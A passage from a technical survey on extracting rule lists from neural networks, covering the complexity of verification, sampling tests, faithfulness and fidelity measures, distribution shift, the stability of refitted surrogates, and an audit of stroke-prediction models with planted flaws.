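4. The output is the sum over all $q$ clauses minus $q-1$, or 0 if that is negative.

With a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and c = 0.4, both clauses in the example equal 0.8, so the output is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. With a = 1 and b = c = 0, both clauses and the output equal 1.

The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1" fails only if the output can reach 1. For that, every clause must reach 1, so each clause must contain at least one positive value. Rounding the inputs then gives true and false values that satisfy the formula. The rule therefore holds exactly when no assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula, so a fast method for checking rules would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

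The other half of the proof shows that checking a rule is no harder than this. If a rule is false, it has an exception, and the certificate records which ReLU units are on or off for that input and which of the rule's conditions hold. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, so confirming that some input fits the record only requires solving a system of linear inequalities, which takes polynomial time.

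The certificate also suggests a way to check rules by trying every combination of hidden units being on or off. For a simple rule, this means solving at most 512 linear problems in a network with nine hidden units, but it could mean solving about $10^{30}$ in one with 100. Thrun's Validity Interval Analysis avoids this search, but it sometimes fails to prove a true rule.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is at least as hard as any problem in co-NP even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so the difficulty does not come from depth. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that hard networks are not just rare, contrived cases that any small disturbance of the weights would remove.

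Wurm shows that when inputs are continuous, no finite set of ordinary rules, even correct ones, can determine a ReLU network's numerical output exactly unless that output is constant. Suppose a network outputs its input, and one rule states that inputs between 0.4 and 0.5 give outputs between 0.4 and 0.5. Another network's output could differ slightly within that range without breaking the rule. Adding rules narrows the ranges but never removes them. Rules can match a network's choice of class exactly, as those from NN2Rules do, but not the continuous score behind it.

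### What the hardness result does not imply

It is tempting to conclude that checking a rule must take exponential time in the worst case. Until October 2026, researchers would have justified this with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables, with some fixed $c$ above 0. OpenAI's AI then refuted the hypothesis. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly

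$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

in which the exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$.

Fortnow points out that the consequences of the hypothesis have lost their support but haven't become false. Checking rules may still take exponential time, but that no longer follows from anything researchers believe. The same caution applies to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), which calls brute-force enumeration "basically best possible" in how its running time depends on the number of inputs. Such claims usually rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and those that rely on it need a new argument.

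The refutation doesn't make checking rules faster either. The algorithm solves 3-SAT and related problems, and translating other problems into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the gain disappears. It has no practical use even for 3-SAT. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

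Rules can be checked in polynomial time for every network if and only if P equals NP, which is still an open question. Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he doesn't expect AI to settle it soon.

### Testing a rule with random queries

A cheaper check is to draw random inputs that satisfy the antecedent and see whether the network ever contradicts the rule. If the rule fails for a share $p$ of such inputs, the chance of seeing no exception in $n$ independent queries is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.1\%$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this is

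$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

If 3,000 queries turn up no exception, one can say with 95% confidence that the rule fails for at most about 0.1% of inputs. For $n$ queries without an exception, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so 300 queries give 1% and 300,000 give 0.001%. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the network, which makes sampling possible for models that no solver could handle.

Only queries that satisfy the antecedent count. If it holds for 2% of inputs, collecting 3,000 useful queries takes about 150,000 random ones. One also has to choose the rule before drawing the queries. If someone tests 100 rules that each fail for 0.1% of inputs, about five will pass 3,000 queries by luck. Showing with 95% confidence that all 100 rules meet the 0.1% limit takes about 7,600 queries per rule.

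A more basic limitation is that the result applies only to the distribution from which the queries were drawn. A rule about loans could pass 3,000 queries resembling last year's applicants and fail for half of the applicants from a new region. Rare exceptions can matter too, since exceptions in 0.1% of a million decisions could affect a thousand people.

A proof covers every input the rule allows, so it can fail solely because of inputs that can't occur, such as a negative age. Adding conditions to the rule can exclude these, but it is much harder to write down every condition that separates plausible patients from implausible ones. A sampling test on realistic data may therefore be more informative than a failed proof when the rule is about people. A rule meant to protect against deliberate manipulation still needs a proof, because an attacker will look for exceptions.

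### Rules about hidden units, with proofs

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that extracts rules from a network and checks them in two ways. It records one layer's activations for many inputs and fits a decision tree that predicts a property of the output, such as "the network correctly answers 5". Each path through the tree that has no exceptions in the training data becomes a rule about hidden units. The tool tests the rules on new data and can then pass a rule to Marabou, a solver that searches for an input on which the rule fails.

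They tried it on a small image network that recognises handwritten digits. These are two of the rules:

| | Rule for the digit 2 | Rule for the digit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 units | 10 units |
| Training images covered | 917 | 4,332 |
| Precision on new images | 94.7% | 100% |
| Share of the digit's new images covered | 18.4% | 78.2% |
| Result of the proof | six of nine other digits ruled out in 20 minutes | proved in 15 seconds |

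The rule for 2 shows why the queries have to be new. It had no exceptions among 917 training images. If those images had been fresh random queries, that result would have made a failure rate above about 0.33% unlikely. But the program had selected the rule because it had no exceptions on those images, and it failed on 5.3% of new images.

The proof for the digit 5 is less impressive than it sounds, because the rule appears to apply to the network's final scores. The layer has ten units, one per digit, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest score. The rule mostly requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and nearly all the other scores to be below 1,800. The rule for the digit 2 concerns an earlier layer, and the solver ran out of time on the remaining three digits.

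The proofs also don't cover every input that satisfies the rule. The tool finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel and each hidden unit across the training images that support the rule, and the solver checks only inputs within those limits. If the proof fails, the tool narrows the limits to the hidden values of one training image. If that fails too, it checks only that image, where the proof is bound to succeed. A report that the tool "proved" a rule therefore means little unless it also states the region the proof covers.

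Gopinath and colleagues also applied the tool to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They looked for rules that predict when CLIP correctly tells cars from trucks, using 263,168 activations per image but only 497 images. With so many activations, a decision tree can easily find some that separate the training images by chance. The rule for correct answers held for every training image it covered, but for only 67.0% of the test images it covered. The published percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, or 67.1%, so the rule was no better than always predicting "correct". Gopinath and colleagues say the rules show potential, but these results don't support that.

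A more promising use is to turn a proved rule about hidden units into a rule about inputs. The procedure starts from a single case, with every input fixed at its value. It then frees the inputs one at a time, keeping each free only if the solver can still prove that the hidden-unit rule holds. The values that remain fixed form an antecedent that guarantees the network's answer. The resulting rule resembles an anchor, but has a proof instead of an estimated precision of 95%.

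### Networks that are formulas

Another way to get exact rules is to train a network that one can read as a formula from the start. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses a logic in which truth values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Its basic operations are

$$\text{not } x = 1-x,\qquad x \text{ and } y = \max(0,\,x+y-1),\qquad x \text{ or } y = \min(1,\,x+y).$$

For the values 0 and 1, these are the ordinary "not", "and" and "or". A unit can compute them if it cuts its sum off below 0 and above 1. With two inputs and weights of 1, the unit computes exactly "x and y" if its bias is −1, and "x or y" if its bias is 0. A weight of −1 negates an input, provided the bias changes to match. If every unit has weights of −1, 0 or 1 and a suitable bias, the whole network can be written as a formula with no loss of fidelity.

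Training is difficult because ordinary training adjusts weights in small steps, and these weights have to end up as whole numbers. Leandro compares three ways of getting whole-number weights on six datasets, with ten runs each. One method rounds the weights during training and always produces whole numbers, but its units often don't match a single logical operation, so its formulas are approximations. Another penalises weights that aren't whole numbers, but on five of the six datasets it produced a network that gives the same answer for every input.

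The third method gave exact results when it worked. It uses shortcut connections that add a layer's input to its output, and the units that combine the two always compute an "and" or an "or". All ten runs reached whole-number weights on the artificial dataset MONK-3, but none did on breast cancer data. Even when Leandro generated the training data from known formulas, the method recovered one formula in one of ten runs and another in five of ten.

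Only one network in these experiments turned into a completely exact formula, "not (body shape or jacket colour)" for MONK-3, which was right for 97.2% of the test cases. Leandro also presents a five-feature formula for heart disease with 85% accuracy, but the paper's summary gives 60.0% for every network trained by that method, so the higher figure is hard to trust.

Average accuracy was poor. On mushroom data, all three methods averaged 66–67%, although Bayesian rule lists classify mushrooms almost perfectly. The formulas can also mislead readers when inputs are only partly true. If two conditions are each 0.6 true, their "and" is only 0.2, and if each is 0.5 true, it is 0. The method works only for networks trained in this special form, so it can't explain a network already in use.

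## Testing faithfulness beyond matching answers, 2020 onwards

For most networks, people cannot obtain an exact rule list, so they judge a surrogate by its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the network on a sample of inputs. A score of 95% does not show whether the list uses the same features as the network, whether the match would hold for other inputs, or whether a second fit would give the same rules. Further queries to the network can settle much of this.

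### Which features the network relies on

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, use an example similar to the following to show that maximising fidelity on one set of data isn't enough. Suppose the patients with diabetes in a hospital's records are exactly those who take the drug metformin. A network answers "high risk" for anyone who takes metformin, and a rule list fitted to its answers reads "if diabetes then high risk, else low risk". The list has 100% fidelity on these records, although its only feature is diabetes, which the network ignores.

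To expose the difference, a tester keeps each patient's record, sets "takes metformin" by a coin toss, and runs both models again.

| Diabetes | Metformin | Share of records | Share after the coin toss | Network | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 50% | 25% | high | high |
| no | no | 50% | 25% | low | low |
| yes | no | 0% | 25% | low | high |
| no | yes | 0% | 25% | high | low |

Fidelity falls to 50% because the network's answer changes for half of the patients, while the list's answers stay the same. Setting each patient's diabetes value by coin toss instead would change half of the list's answers and none of the network's. Repeating this test for every feature shows how much each model relies on each one.

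The drop is smaller when the feature is rare. If 10% of patients have diabetes, and the tester shuffles the metformin column so that 10% still take the drug, the two models agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of patients. This is lower than the 90% agreement with the network that a model would get by always answering "low risk".

Tests like this can also miss a feature that matters. If a network answers "high risk" for any record that lists diabetes or metformin, deleting one of them from a record that lists both doesn't change the answer. *Unifying VXAI* gives the same warning about redundant features. The coin toss also creates patients unlike any in the records, and the network's answers for them matter only if such patients could exist.

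### Comparing rankings of features

Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, call agreement on answers external fidelity. Internal fidelity is whether the surrogate also reaches its answers in the way the original model does, which they describe as "notably hard to assess". The usual method ranks the features by importance for each model and compares the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

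$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

If the network ranks the features age, income, job, postcode and the rule list ranks them income, age, job, postcode, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed. Kendall's τ is therefore (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

This measure works poorly for short rule lists. A list that uses three of 20 features leaves the other 17 tied in last place, so it doesn't order 136 of the 190 feature pairs. Other versions, such as the alignment score for CGX, put more weight on the top of the ranking, or compare SHAP values directly, as Yuan and colleagues describe.

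A more serious weakness is that the network's own ranking is only an estimate. Some versions of SHAP fill in a missing feature from similar real cases. In the hospital data, diabetes and metformin can each be worked out from the other, so such a version would give them equal credit in both models. The rankings would be identical, and the test would miss the difference it is meant to find.

Feature rankings also depend on the inputs used to compute them. Burger explained 250 decisions of a random forest trained on census data, each time fitting a weighted sum of six features to the forest's outputs for similar people. Drawing a second sample from the same people changed the feature with the largest weight in 8% of cases. Shuffling each feature separately changed the top feature in 20.4% of cases, although the average squared disagreement with the forest on test cases stayed between 0.0064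 and 0.0066. LIME's method of generating neighbours changed the top feature in 90% of cases, and its weighted sums also matched the forest much less closely.

Few researchers have worked on better measures. *Unifying VXAI* found 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. For surrogate models, 34 publications propose measures of agreement with the model's answers, and only three propose measures of internal fidelity. These figures count original proposals, not how often people use them, but they fit the rule-extraction literature, where agreement with the model's answers is usually the only test. The review also found that few measures come with a threshold for a good score, and that evaluation can be circular because programs often build an explanation by maximising the same score later used to judge it.

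Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, require the surrogate to match feature importance as well as the network's answers. They reason that several surrogates can match a network's answers perfectly while working differently inside, and that recording more than the answers narrows the choice of surrogate. For each input, their program stores the network's answer and up to three features that LIME scores highest, then builds rules that use only those features. When a new input contradicts the rules, the program extends a rule, adds one or breaks one up. If three features can't separate two inputs with different answers, it allows a fourth and starts again.

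The resulting rules match every stored input by design, so their fidelity on those inputs is not evidence of fidelity on new ones. Testing them against LIME's rankings would also be circular. A reader also has to run LIME, and therefore the network, to learn which rules apply to a new case.

### Language models that agree for different reasons

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured reliance by removing parts of the input. They wanted to know whether researchers can learn about a closed language model, which they can only query, by studying an open one. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short texts. For each question $x$ they computed

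$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes}\mid x) - \log P(\text{no}\mid x),$$

which measures how strongly a model leans towards "yes". They then deleted one sentence at a time, 27,516 in all, and recorded how much $\ell$ changed.

Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation, $r^2$, between two models' values of $\ell$. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between their changes in $\ell$. Both are 1 if one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The table gives medians over all pairs of models.

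| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All, removing sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All, removing single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Correct answer "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer "yes", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "no", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

In the first two rows, models whose answers to a question lean the same way often differ in which parts of the text influence those answers. When Chlenski and colleagues repeated the measurement, attributions agreed at 0.913 or more, so random variation in the outputs can't explain the difference. Across seven test settings, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons.

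The other rows make the result less clear-cut. Most models lean towards the correct answer, whether it is "yes" or "no", which alone produces a high correlation. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap nearly disappears, and among those that both models get right it reverses. The last two rows are partly an effect of selection, since keeping only correct answers leaves less variation in $\ell$ to correlate. Still, much of the 0.718 evidently comes from both models tending to be right. Similarly, a rule list can have high fidelity to a network on an easy task just because both are usually right.

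High agreement on answers still doesn't guarantee high agreement on reasons. Attribution fidelity was below 0.6 in every row, so one model's response to a deletion didn't explain a good part of the other's.

The open models distributed their attention over the text in nearly the same way (a median $r^2$ of 0.904), but one model's attention barely predicted which deletions would affect another ($r^2$ of 0.002). This is a reason for caution about methods that read rules from hidden layers, since a pattern inside a network can be easy to find and have little effect on its answers.

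Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. For the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for guessing. For the remaining questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Selecting the questions on which Qwen was most confident in its answer did not help.

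None of these surrogates was a rule list, and none was trained to imitate its target, so the numbers don't apply to a rule list that imitates a network, but the same test can be used. One can change a feature and check whether the list's answer changes in the same cases as the network's. This requires only queries, not estimated rankings.

### When the inputs change

Fidelity can also fall because the population changes. There is a simple limit on how far. Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs used to measure fidelity and $Q$ the new one. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of inputs:

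$$TV(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

One such set consists of the inputs on which the list and the network agree. Its probability under $P$ is the old fidelity, and its probability under $Q$ is the new one. The two can therefore differ by at most the distance, so

$$\text{fidelity under } Q \;\ge\; \text{fidelity under } P - TV(P,Q).$$

A list with 95% fidelity is guaranteed only 75% fidelity after a shift with a distance of 0.2. Suppose a bank moves into a region where 20% of applicants have no credit history, a group missing from its old data. If these applicants replace ones on whom the list and the network agreed, and the list disagrees with the network on all the new applicants, fidelity falls to exactly 75%. The coin toss in the hospital example is a shift with a distance of 0.5, and fidelity dropped by the full 50 points.

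Disagreement can rise much less if the new population only has more of a familiar group. If the share of self-employed applicants rises from 30% to 50% and nothing else changes, the distance is again 0.2. But no kind of applicant becomes more than 50/30 = 1.67 times as common, so disagreement can rise from 5% to at most 8.3%.

For real data with many features, the general limit is often too weak to use. If a program can tell old cases from new ones with 80% accuracy, given equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the limit guarantees at most 35% agreement. It is better to run the list and the network on a sample of new cases and count how often they agree. This doesn't require the true outcomes, because fidelity measures only whether the list matches the network.

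If the new population isn't known in advance, one can fit the surrogate to withstand a range of shifts. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani minimise the largest loss over a set $\Delta$ of small changes to a few features:

$$\min_{g}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\bigl[L\bigl(g(x+\delta),\,f(x+\delta)\bigr)\bigr].$$

For rule sets, they approximate this by making several randomly changed copies of each training case. A rule counts as wrong for a case if the network gives a different answer for any of the copies.

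They fitted explanations of a five-layer network to data from one place and tested them on data from another. The baseline was MUSE, which fits rules without allowing for shifts in the data. The last column gives results for a version that divides the data into clusters and fits a robust rule set to each, with MUSE limited to a similar size. Each cell gives fidelity on the original data, then on the new data.

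| Data | MUSE | One robust rule set | Several robust rule sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, two states | 75%, 59% | 64%, 61% | 82%, 77% |
| School pupils, two districts | 66%, 51% | 65%, 63% | 73%, 71% |
| Patients, two counties | 79%, 61% | 73%, 69% | 84%, 78% |

A single robust rule set lost far less fidelity than MUSE when the population changed, but on the bail data it started 11 points lower and ended only two points higher. The clustered version was better on both counts. Part of its advantage may come from having a separate model for each cluster rather than from the protection against shift.

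In another of their experiments, the correct rules were known. They trained a readable rule set on defendants from one state, treated it as the black box, and used each method to explain it with data on defendants from the other state. MUSE recovered 4.4 of the original rules, and the single robust rule set recovered 6.2. Such tests come closest to measuring faithfulness directly, but they are rare because nobody knows the true rules behind a real network.

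### Fitting the surrogate again

If refitting gives different rules, the first set can't be the only good description of the network. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that what people learn from an extracted tree may depend more on the particular sample than on the model the tree imitates. Local surrogates have the same problem, since many different ones often explain a single case about equally well (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, *EXPLAINREDUCE*, 2025).

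Changing the random seed isn't always enough to test whether rules recur across refits. CGX returns the same rules for every seed, so one has to draw new queries as well. Even if a rule appears in all of ten refits, one can say with 95% confidence only that it would appear in at least 74% of refits. Raising the 74% to 95% requires the rule to appear in all of 59 refits.

*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) fitted 100 trees, each with three levels of splits, to a model for breast cancer data. The most common structure appeared in only 11 of them. The paper then started with 1,000 generated inputs and drew more, up to 100,000, until the best candidate was clearly ahead. This raised the number of trees with the same structure to 94 out of 100. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) proves that its own extracted trees converge as the number of queries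 grows, which gives a theoretical reason to expect this improvement.

A stable tree can still misrepresent what the model relies on. In the breast cancer experiment, the most common tree began with the radius of the cell nuclei and the runner-up with their perimeter. These measurements are almost interchangeable, since Burger found a correlation of about 0.998 between average radius and average perimeter in the same dataset. With more queries, the program chose radius nearly every time. This may be only because radius matches the model's answers very slightly better, and the model may well use perimeter.

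It is also hard to decide whether two fits agree. Comparing the text of the rules is too strict, since "age over 50" and "age over 51" count as different. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) instead checks whether two trees divide the same test cases into the same groups. It uses the Rand index, the share of pairs of cases that both trees put together or both keep apart. For a rule list, a group would be the cases caught by one rule.

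Suppose one list groups five cases as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and the other groups them as {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. Six of the ten pairs are either together in both lists or separate in both, so the index is 0.6. The paper assumes that rules which divide the cases identically also have the same interpretation. The hospital example contradicts this, because a list based on diabetes and one based on metformin would divide the patients identically and score 1.

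### Planted flaws

One reason to want a faithful surrogate is to find a model's faults, and researchers can test this by planting faults on purpose. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did so with records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. They trained four kinds of model, including neural networks, to predict death and to predict death or dependency within six months. They then made 24 copies of these eight models and gave each copy one of three kinds of flaw:

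- an underestimated risk for a subgroup of 6–13% of patients, by 1 in log-odds (enough to turn a risk of 50% into 27%)
- a reversed effect of a known risk factor
- a sudden step of 1 in log-odds at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only query the models and had no information about which ones had flaws. Each time, it had to write a surrogate as a sum of simple terms and separately list the audited model's problems.

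The surrogates reproduced the models' log-odds with an average $R^2$ of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The average for neural networks was 0.941. The surrogates did well partly because the models were simple. Eshbaugh uses the $R^2$ of a linear surrogate to measure how close to linear a network is, and here an analyst's surrogate, which mostly added up separate effects, reached 0.959. The language model's surrogates left about 40% less error than the analyst's, but they needed a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. A doctor could not read either kind at a glance.

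Access to the weights hardly helped. The language model audited two networks both with their weights loaded and through queries alone, and $R^2$ was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. CGX also obtained only small gains from hidden layers.

The audits found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and ranked it first in 68 of them. All three misses were for the model with the smallest reversed effect. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. The language model's prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how well the language model would find one that nobody had anticipated.

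But close imitation did not expose the flaws. The surrogate and the list of problems were separate parts of the reply, and a surrogate can have a high $R^2$ and still miss the flaw entirely. The clearest example is the analyst's surrogate for the logistic regressions, which has the same form as the unflawed models and no exact term for a sudden step or for a subgroup defined by several conditions. Yet its $R^2$ was at least 0.968 for all six flawed copies. Even if a flaw matters a great deal to the 6% of patients it affects, it has little effect on $R^2$, which is averaged over all patients.

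The lists of problems had many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those that failed were real but small, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. In 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, the language model listed at least one problem. Its reports were useful mainly because anyone can check them with further queries.

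Liu and Yang also tested whether surprising patterns in the unflawed models held for patients who joined the trial later. Of 601 such patterns, 11% did, compared with 6% of randomly chosen ones. A faithful description of a model includes the noise it has learned, so it can contain patterns that are not true of patients.

Rule lists would face extra difficulties in this experiment. Mining with a minimum support of 10% would discard many of the planted subgroups before the search began, and a length penalty could remove the others. A reversed effect would be hard to recognise in a later rule, which covers only patients the earlier rules did not match. Jumps in risk would be even harder to recognise, because a list turns even a smooth rise into jumps. A jump in the list is therefore not evidence of one in the network, and checking for one requires querying the network on both sides of the cut-off.
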